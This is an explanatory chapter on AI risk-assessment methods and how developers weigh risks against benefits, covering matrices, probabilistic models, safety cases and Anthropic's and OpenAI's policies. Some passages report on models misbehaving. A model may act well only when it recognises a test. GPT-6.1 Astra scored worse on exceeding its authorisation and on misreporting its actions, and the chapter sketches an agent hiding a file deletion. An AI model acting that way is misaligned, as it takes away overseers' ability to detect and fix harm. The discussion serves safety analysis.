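Suppose the city does this for its claim-ranking tool, and each rank represents ten times the likelihood or severity of the rank below it. Likelihood runs from once in 10,000 years (rank 1) to once a year (rank 5), and severity runs from one household losing a payment (rank 1) to 10,000 households losing one (rank 5).

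| Risk | Likelihood rank | Severity rank | Score | Expected households a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker misreads a flag | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| A fault stops every payment in the city | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| A bad update stops payments in one district | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.1 |

The district fault gets the highest score, although its expected harm is only a tenth of that of either other risk, because the city treated ranks as quantities. Here, a risk with a likelihood rank of 4 is 100 times as likely as one with a rank of 2, not twice as likely. Adding these particular ranks would put the district fault last, which is correct if expected harm is the measure. But few real scales have such even steps, and severity often has no natural unit.

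Although the other two risks tie at 5 and have the same expected harm, they are very different problems. The city can fix one missed payment with a phone call, but it would run out of emergency money and staff if 10,000 households missed their rent in the same week. Reviewers can't see this difference in the score, so they should keep both ranks in the report, along with a sentence on what would happen.

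Scores can also look more precise than they are. If each likelihood and severity rank covers a tenfold range, two risks in the same square can differ in expected harm by a factor of almost 100. A small change in an estimate can push a risk over a boundary and raise its score from 6 to 9. If three reviewers rank a harm's severity as 2, 2 and 5, averaging gives a 3, which looks like agreement on a moderate harm even though one reviewer expects a disaster.

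Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty, especially when organisations use them to compare risks in different fields or to divide a budget. Discrimination and other harms to rights are hard to score. The EU's Code of Practice lets developers of general-purpose models choose among several formats, including a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Ranges are more informative because readers can see how wide they are and compare them with what happens later.

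A risk matrix is still a reasonable way to sort a risk register with 80 entries into those that need attention this month and those that can wait, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to launch a system.

### Probabilistic risk models

A probabilistic risk model breaks a path to harm into steps and estimates each one separately. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that researchers applied in 2025 to nine models of cyber risk. The researchers chose representative scenarios and turned each into a sequence of events, with numbers such as how often attackers try and how often a step succeeds. They first estimated these numbers without AI as a baseline, then used benchmarks and other indicators to estimate how AI would change them. Finally, they combined the results statistically.

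The table applies the same idea to ransomware, in which attackers lock a firm's data and demand money to release it. All the figures are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks attempted a year | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| An employee opens the malicious file | 10% | 15% |
| The malware gets past the firm's defences | 20% | 30% |
| The attackers lock data the firm needs | 50% | 50% |
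| Successful attacks a year | 100 | 450 |
| Total loss, at €50,000 per attack | €5 million | €22.5 million |

The marginal risk from AI is €17.5 million a year. Together, the changes in the table multiply the loss by 4.5 (2 × 1.5 × 1.5), although a reviewer who looked at each one alone might have called it modest.

The inputs come from very different sources. Incident reports and insurance claims can help with the baseline. Usage data can show whether criminals are trying to use a model for phishing, and an uplift trial can measure how much faster people work with it. Capability evaluations help with technical steps, such as writing the malware, but their results don't convert easily into probabilities. A model that solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises won't necessarily write malware that gets past a dentist's antivirus software 60% of the time. Someone has to judge how the two rates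 are related, and Ziosi and colleagues find that researchers have barely studied how well experts make such judgements about frontier AI.

The final figure should therefore be a range. Suppose experts think AI could leave the number of attempts unchanged or as much as triple it, and leave the success rate of each of the next two steps unchanged or as much as double it. Total losses could then be anywhere from the baseline of €5 million to 12 times that, or €60 million. A computer can draw a random value for each uncertain input, calculate the loss, and repeat this thousands of times. If every value in each range is equally likely and the inputs vary independently, about nine in ten results fall between €10 million and €40 million.

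Independence is a strong assumption. A more capable model would probably write better phishing messages and better malware, and might also attract more attackers. If all three inputs rose and fell together, nine in ten results would lie between about 1.2 and 11 times the baseline. That range is much wider than it would be with independent inputs, even though the experts' estimates for each step are the same.

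The main advantage over a matrix is that people can disagree about something specific. If a security firm has evidence that employees open 12% of AI-written phishing files rather than 15%, reviewers can change that number and see that the loss falls to €18 million. They can also see which steps matter most and where defenders could interrupt the attack.

But a risk model can only include the paths to harm that somebody thought of. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier model may create many interacting scenarios for a single kind of risk, and that nobody has settled how to express them in one measure or even several. For loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, there is almost no historical data for estimating a baseline. A probability such as 0.3% would therefore mostly reflect the opinion of whoever supplied the inputs. It could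 still be worth including in the assessment, as long as it is labeled as an opinion.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The writer divides a main claim into smaller claims that would together make it true and supports each with evidence, but doesn't give a final score.

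For the claim-ranking tool, the main claim might be that no household will miss its rent because of a wrong flag. The city could support this with three smaller claims: the tool can't stop payments, caseworkers catch wrong flags before acting on them, and anyone wrongly flagged gets emergency money within two days. Suppose the software settings prove the first claim, but a test with planted errors shows that caseworkers catch only 40% of wrong flags. The argument then depends heavily on the emergency payments, so the city should test those next. On a questionnaire, the city might have earned points for human review just by ticking a box.

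Developers of frontier models have started to use safety cases, but mostly for particular risks. Ziosi and colleagues cite Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples. Some researchers want developers to go further and argue that the probability of a catastrophe will stay below an acceptable level for as long as a model is in use.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea before a model is released. The company believes developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

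The argument has to cover three layers of protection, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Training should make misbehaviour unlikely, which includes finding and fixing tasks a model could pass by cheating. Containment should keep a misbehaving model inside its sandbox. Monitoring should catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and training should pause automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time.

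These layers can fail together. A model that recognises a test may behave well during training, avoid attacking the sandbox while testers are watching and give the monitors nothing to detect. OpenAI's guidelines address this partly by calling for researchers to track whether models notice they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A good safety case would need evidence on this, since separate arguments about each of the three layers wouldn't cover it.

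OpenAI also set out how people should challenge the argument:

- Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
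- Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument holds.
- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, staff must begin the procedure for pausing every affected run.

The dissent report is probably the most useful of these. People who write an argument that their own project is safe tend to look for evidence that supports it, so it helps to have someone look for evidence against it. The dissenter still works for OpenAI, though, and may hesitate to delay a colleague's run for months. The company has tried to change the incentives of each run's leaders by making them directly responsible for the run's safety case and including safety in their performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so they are evidence of what the company intends, not of how well the process works.

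In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for later stages too. The company keeps models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them to the public.

A more basic objection is that engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies whose failures they understood well. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a safety case can't rule out unknown risks, and that a long, orderly document might create a false sense of safety. The gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers is a useful test of this objection. A safety case would have needed evidence that the classifiers ran on every route to the models, and a reviewer who asked for it might have discovered the contractors' platforms. But the safety case could also have repeated the company's incomplete list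 of routes and looked just as convincing.

### Ratings in words

Many assessments end with a rating such as "low" or "moderate". Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, mainly because it had become less certain about how its models behave and how well it could monitor them.

It may seem strange to raise a risk rating because of uncertainty, but the arithmetic supports it. Suppose a reviewer is confident that the chance of a disaster is one in 1,000. New evidence then persuades her that there is a 10% chance she has misunderstood the system, in which case the true figure is one in 50. Her overall estimate becomes:

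0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029

That is almost three times her original estimate, even though she still thinks one in 1,000 is the most likely figure. When the possible errors are mostly on the dangerous side, knowing less should raise the rating. Canada's instruction to choose the lowest score for an unknown answer can lower it instead.

Rating a risk in words is sometimes more honest than giving a number. If nobody can say whether a probability is nearer to one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, printing "0.04%" would mislead people. But readers interpret words very differently. One might take "low" to mean one chance in 100, which would be frighteningly high for a catastrophe, and another might take it to mean one in a million. Two companies can also use the same word for very different risks, and a company can keep using the same word for years while the risk grows.

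A rough probability range next to the rating, even one as wide as one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, would solve much of this. Readers could then tell whether a change from "very low" to "low" meant a higher best guess, a wider range or both. More testing might bring the rating back down if only the range has widened, but if the best guess has risen, the developer probably needs better safeguards.

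## Weighing the remaining risk against the benefits

Even when a system's risk is rated "low", the decision to use it also depends on how much risk is too much and on what people would lose without it. The acceptance criterion is the rule for making that decision. Most organisations rely on one of five such rules or a mixture of them, and a system can pass one rule and fail another on the same facts.

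| Rule | Go ahead if | Information needed | Information left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit with a safety margin | Risk or capability stays below a preset line | Test results and how wrong they could be | Benefits |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Any further safeguard would cost far more than the harm it prevents | Cost and effect of each possible safeguard | Whether the system is worth having |
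| Expected net benefit | Expected benefits exceed expected harms | Size and probability of every gain and loss | Who gains and who loses |
| Proportionality | The system serves a legitimate aim, works, has no milder alternative and strikes a fair balance | Effects on rights, and the alternatives | Harms that involve no right |
| Marginal risk | The system adds little to existing risk | What other systems can already do | Total risk |

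### Limits and safety margins

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses fixed limits. Developers who sign it define tiers of risk in advance, usually as levels of capability, and explain which tiers they consider acceptable. They must add a safety margin, because a model may gain abilities after the tests, the tests may have missed some, and the safeguards may fail. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must respond, for example by restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

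Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 60 on a hacking test would need stronger protections. Its past tests have understated scores by up to 8 points, and new tools usually add another 5 before the next assessment. The developer should then add the protections when a model scores 47.

A limit that a company publishes before testing is hard to relax afterwards, and outsiders can check whether the company kept to it. Under such a limit, a developer also can't argue that large profits make up for a chance of catastrophe. But a model that could speed up cancer research faces the same limit as one with trivial uses. Someone also has to choose the limit, and OpenAI's preliminary pass mark for its virus-shell test showed how much can depend on that choice. The Code also leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

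### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a mine collapse, the Court of Appeal held that an employer can leave out a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a second caseworker for the claim-ranking tool would cost the city €60,000 a year and prevent 12 wrongly stopped payments, each doing €3,000 of harm. A plain comparison of costs and benefits would reject the hire, because it prevents only €36,000 of harm. If a cost is "grossly disproportionate" only when it is more than three times the harm prevented, the city must pay up to €108,000 to prevent that harm, so it has to hire the caseworker.

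This rule pushes an organisation to keep improving a system that is already under the limit. It also favours safety when the figures are rough, as they usually are for AI safeguards. But a dangerous system can pass once nobody can think of another affordable safeguard. Britain's Health and Safety Executive deals with this by adding outer limits. Its 2001 guidance treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as normally intolerable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

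Under a related rule in the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must remove or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". This wording is stricter on paper because it doesn't mention cost. Providers must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for that.

### Expected net benefit

Of the five rules, only expected net benefit fully accounts for the downsides of rejecting an AI system. For example, if a benefits office turns down a tool that makes fewer mistakes than its staff, more people will be wrongly refused benefits.

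The calculation works well for frequent, moderate harms that somebody has measured, but badly for rare disasters. Suppose a model brings benefits of $5 billion a year and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of the disaster is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $0.1 billion a year and the model easily passes. If the chance is one in 100, the expected harm is $10 billion a year and the model fails. Experts could reasonably defend either probability, so the result depends mostly on which expert the company asked.

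### Proportionality

European courts use a proportionality test when a government measure interferes with a right. The measure must have a legitimate aim and be suitable, meaning it helps to achieve that aim. It must be necessary, meaning no less intrusive measure would work about as well. The gain must also justify the interference.

Suppose the city wants its tool to read claimants' bank transactions, which would find 60 faulty claims a month, while checking wage records would find 55. Reading bank transactions is suitable, but it probably fails on necessity, since finding five more claims is a small gain for seeing where thousands of people shop, drink and see a doctor. The proposal might have passed on an estimate of net benefit, because the loss of privacy has no monetary price.

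The District Court of The Hague applied this kind of test in 2020 to SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from several government bodies to flag people for possible benefit fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it found that the law behind SyRI failed to strike a fair balance with the right to private life, partly because the government had withheld the risk model, so nobody outside could check how the system worked.

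Proportionality protects people whose interests would be outweighed if benefits and harms were simply added up. But it is fairly unpredictable, because two judges can agree on every fact and still disagree about the balance. Whether a measure counts as necessary depends on which alternatives someone proposed. The test also doesn't help much with harm spread thinly over millions of people.

### Marginal risk

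If attackers can already get the same help from three rival models, withholding a fourth protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. This is the best argument for judging a model by marginal risk, and it is strongest for a small developer whose model is well behind the frontier.

But small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If 20 developers each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, together they add about 2 points. A developer also needs to know how well its rivals' safeguards work, but rivals seldom disclose this, and the developer has an incentive to assume those safeguards are weak.

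### Who gains and who bears the harm

Suppose a tool saves 100,000 taxpayers €30 each and costs 200 families €10,000 each. The gain is €3 million and the loss €2 million, so the tool passes a test of expected net benefit. Economists sometimes defend such a result because the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but that is a poor defence if nobody pays the compensation. The city could make it a good one by setting aside €2 million of the savings and paying families within days of finding an error.

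If the families aren't compensated, the city has to decide how much weight to give each group's money. If losing a euro hurts the families twice as much as gaining one helps the taxpayers, the loss counts as €4 million and the tool fails the test. Consent matters too. A patient who agrees to an AI-assisted operation takes a risk for her own good, while a welfare claimant bears a risk so that the city can save money.

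Money can't repair some harms, such as a death after a missed diagnosis or the years a wrongly accused parent spent apart from a child. Courts award damages in such cases because they have nothing better to offer, and the size of the award doesn't show what the loss was worth. For these harms, it makes more sense to set a limit first and compare benefits only among the options that stay within it. For example, the city might require human confirmation before any payment stops, and then choose the cheapest tool that meets this condition.

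Even then, reviewers have to compare unlike things, such as euros, wrongful refusals and tonnes of carbon. They can often avoid pricing each one by calculating the price at which the decision would change. Suppose a tool saves €300,000 a year more than its alternative but leaves 20 more people with a wrongful refusal that nobody corrects. The two options break even at €15,000 per person. Councillors may not be able to put an exact figure on an uncorrected refusal, but they can probably say whether the harm outweighs a saving of €15,000. Three tonnes of carbon dioxide at $200 a tonne come to only $600, which is too little to affect this choice.

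Adding up risks of the same kind can also change a verdict. If a company faces four independent risks of catastrophe, each with a yearly chance of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about one in 250. Across five such companies, it is about one in 50. The total risk may therefore not be low even if a report rates each risk "low".

### When more information is worth having

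Reviewers could ask questions indefinitely, so they need a way to tell which answers matter. Suppose a tool would bring benefits of €2 million a year and cause harm of either €1 million or €4 million a year, which reviewers consider equally likely. The table shows the net result in millions of euros.

| | Harm is 1 | Harm is 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tool | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Refuse the tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |
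| Run a perfect test, then decide | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |

Without a test, the office should refuse the tool, because using it would lose €0.5 million on average. With a perfect test, the office would use the tool only in the good case. It would gain €1 million half the time and lose nothing otherwise, for an average gain of €0.5 million. If the decision covers only the first year, the office should therefore pay no more than €0.5 million for the test.

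Real tests make mistakes. If a test identifies the right case with probability *p*, whichever case is true, and the office uses the tool only after a good result, the test's value in millions of euros is:

0.5 × (*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2) = 0.5 × (3*p* − 2)

A test that is right 80% of the time is worth €0.2 million, less than half as much as a perfect one. At 67%, its value falls to about zero, because a good result would no longer be enough to convince the office to use the tool. An unreliable test can therefore waste money even if it is cheap and the question is important.

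Now suppose the tool's benefit is €5 million. That exceeds the harm whether the harm is €1 million or €4 million, so even a perfect test wouldn't change the office's choice. The result might still help with choosing safeguards or setting aside compensation. But if the office's rule were a fixed limit of €3 million of harm a year, the same test would determine whether it could use the tool. Before commissioning a test, reviewers should write down which result would change their decision.

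Sometimes the quickest test is a trial on real cases. In the first example, if one month of use were certain to reveal any harm, the trial would lose about €42,000 on average, and using the tool for the other 11 months in the good case would bring in €458,000 on average. A three-month laboratory test would leave only nine months of use, worth €375,000 on average before subtracting the cost of the test. The trial looks better financially, but in the bad case it does €333,000 of harm to people in a month. It is a reasonable choice if the office can undo that harm. If the harm is permanent, or if the developer can't recall the system, as with downloadable weights, the slower test is usually worth the wait.

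### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, a frontier developer, mixes these rules in its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's RSP relied on fixed limits. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that each capability level had its own required protections, and that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it reached a level without them. An escape clause let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent protections. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the pause commitment and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry.

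Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe how Anthropic chose which catastrophic risks to assess, how each could happen, what its models can do and how they behave, and what safeguards are in place. It must then estimate the remaining risk from each threat and overall. The company also has to report where its safeguards differed from its previous description and which safety goals it missed.

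The report must include a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic states whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The policy does not specify a method or unit for this comparison, or any result that would require the company to stop.

More is required when Anthropic relies on marginal risk. If it finds that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies continuing partly by what rivals are doing, the report must also cover:

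- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its current models or building more capable ones
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

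This is a decent answer to the main problem with marginal risk, because Anthropic has to disclose a high total risk even if its own contribution is small. But the four items of extra analysis are compulsory only if Anthropic itself first decides that the industry's risk is high.

The policy also includes commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay if necessary. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that these commitments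 don't cover the most likely situation, in which a strong competitor has weaker safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead.

### How the reports argue for benefits

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It argued that the risks were low and that staying at the frontier let it do good in ways it otherwise couldn't. It said it could direct its models towards especially beneficial uses, develop safety practices cheap enough for rivals to copy, and inform governments and the public about AI. Its examples included research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in four weeks, and discounts of 70% to 75% for nonprofits.

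Anthropic deliberately left out the benefits of AI in general and counted only the benefits the company adds. This is the right comparison, because a developer that measures its harm against rivals' models should measure its benefits the same way. If its model finds a cure that a competitor's model would have found a month later, the developer should count only the benefit of having the cure a month earlier.

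The report also admitted a downside that is hard to measure. Anthropic's progress can speed up other developers, who may copy its models' outputs, learn from its methods or attract more investment because Anthropic has shown that AI makes money. Anthropic listed arguments that faster progress raises the risk, such as less time for safety research and regulation, and arguments that faster progress lowers the risk, such as preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. It didn't decide between them, and called the issue a meaningful caveat to its findings of low risk. Mowshowitz thinks acceleration quite obviously increases the risk, and finds Anthropic's arguments to the contrary unconvincing.

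The chapter on benefits doesn't estimate their total size, which matters because even a low probability can mean a large expected harm. In the August report, as Mowshowitz recounts, Anthropic wrote that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. For an attack with a novel biological weapon far worse than that, the high end of its estimates was one in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year. Suppose such an attack would cost $100 trillion and Anthropic's models raised its yearly probability by a tenth, to 0.22%. The models would then add $20 billion a year in expected harm. Their true contribution could be far smaller, but in either case, citing discounts for nonprofits wouldn't show whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

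Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives more concrete evidence. Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. These are real gains, but the company chose the examples itself. To use them in a cost-benefit test, it would have to show how much of the work a rival's model could have done.

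By August, Anthropic had raised three of its four main risk ratings to "low", matching the fourth. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company still found that benefits outweighed risks, but acknowledged that this could change as its systems become more capable. If the benefits were far larger than the risks before, a one-step rise in risk wouldn't change the verdict. Readers can't tell whether they were, because neither the benefits nor the risks have a number.

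### Criticism, and the company's reasons

Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted attention and might have prompted governments to act, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and justifies going ahead will probably have less effect. They also note that the new system relies largely on self-reporting, and that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

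Mowshowitz is harsher, objecting that no finding in a Risk Report automatically blocks a release, and that Anthropic promises to make a strong argument and then decides for itself whether it has done so. He responds to the August verdict that Anthropic's work passes a cost-benefit test by saying the company "cannot be objective about this", though he sees merit on both sides.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that no single company controls the total risk. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund also explain that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a new level, because doing so would trigger costly protections or even a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), adds in *We Must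 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrict their models, so it isn't a fixed probability that society either accepts or refuses.

Williams and Freund largely accept the first two reasons, and became more positive about the policy as they studied it. They doubt Anthropic would ever have paused, and prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. That seems a fair view of the company's candour, but it is less reassuring about its decisions. Almost every benefit in the February report depends on Anthropic remaining a frontier developer, so the argument favours continuing whatever the tests find, unless the risk becomes very large. If no plausible finding would make Anthropic stop, its Risk Reports can inform regulators, rivals and the public, but they can't help it decide whether to continue.

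Anthropic has since met some of the criticism. Version 3.1 stated that it may consider pausing even when none of its competitor commitments requires it, and version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The trust hadn't used this power for the August report, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks it should next time. (METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, under a separate arrangement.)

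The company has also kept revising its threshold for automated AI research, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Under version 3.4, the threshold isn't met if AI tools keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic reasons that steady progress doesn't point to a runaway acceleration. The distinction is coherent, but a model could double researchers' progress compared with what they would have achieved without it and still not meet the threshold. Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes need to relax a rule, but wants them to make real sacrifices before they do, since people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why a limit shouldn't apply.

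### Findings that changed a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to use it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from October.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it did only what it was authorised to do and whether it accurately reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The two failings are worse together because hiding an unauthorised action makes it harder to fix. Somebody can restore files the same day if an agent reports deleting them without permission, but if it conceals the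 deletion, the loss may go unnoticed until someone needs the files.

OpenAI's explanation resembles a fixed limit set relative to the previous model. Such a limit catches a decline early and is easy to explain. It doesn't show that the predecessor was safe enough, so a run of equally flawed models could all pass. In this case, users also lost fairly little when OpenAI refused to release the model, since it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

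Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The argument is strong because the outcome depended on the priorities of a few executives. A competitor with the same test results and less cash could have gone ahead. A company that refuses also gives up revenue while its rivals don't, which is the same problem Anthropic cites for dropping its pause commitment. A regulator that applied the same limit to every company would largely remove that disadvantage.

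Findings can also change how a developer trains or releases a model. Anthropic discovered a bug that had taught an early version of Mythos 5 to misbehave when it was only supposed to learn to report misbehaviour. Mowshowitz reports that further training largely corrected the problem, but the company still restarted training from a point before the error. It had earlier delayed the wider release of Mythos Preview and given selected partners access first. Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, is for internal use only, but this is weaker evidence of caution because the model may simply be too specialised to sell.

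In both OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra and Amsterdam's decision to drop Smart Check, someone had the authority to say no, and the results arrived before the organisation depended on the system. Many assessments don't meet both conditions. Amsterdam would have found it much harder to act on the same error rates if it had already dismissed half of its caseworkers.

### How presentation affects the decision

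The people who make these decisions rarely read the whole assessment. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Edyta Bogucka, Marios Constantinides, Sanja Šćepanović and Daniele Quercia (2025) studied whether a shorter format helps. They worked with 12 people in three focus groups to design a compact visual card that shows an AI system's risks and benefits.

They then tested it online with 235 participants. Some were AI developers, some were compliance experts, and the rest were members of the public chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race. Each participant received either the card or a full impact assessment report and wrote an email supporting or opposing the proposed system. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

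The result is encouraging, particularly for members of the public, who might otherwise leave the decision to people who can read a long technical report. But a well-argued email can still support the wrong decision, and the study didn't test whether readers would notice if the card left out something important. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each combination of group and format had only about 39 people, so the study is better evidence that the card helps in general than that it helps one group more than another.

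A short format also gives whoever fills it in more influence over the reader's judgment. Suppose a card for a national benefits tool correctly states that it "saves €2 million a year" and "makes an error in one claim in 10,000". The benefit is a yearly total, but the harm is a rate. If the agency handles 2 million claims a year, the tool makes 200 errors. The card should give both figures as yearly totals, because they are much easier to weigh against each other that way. It should also give the number of errors that would occur each year without the tool.
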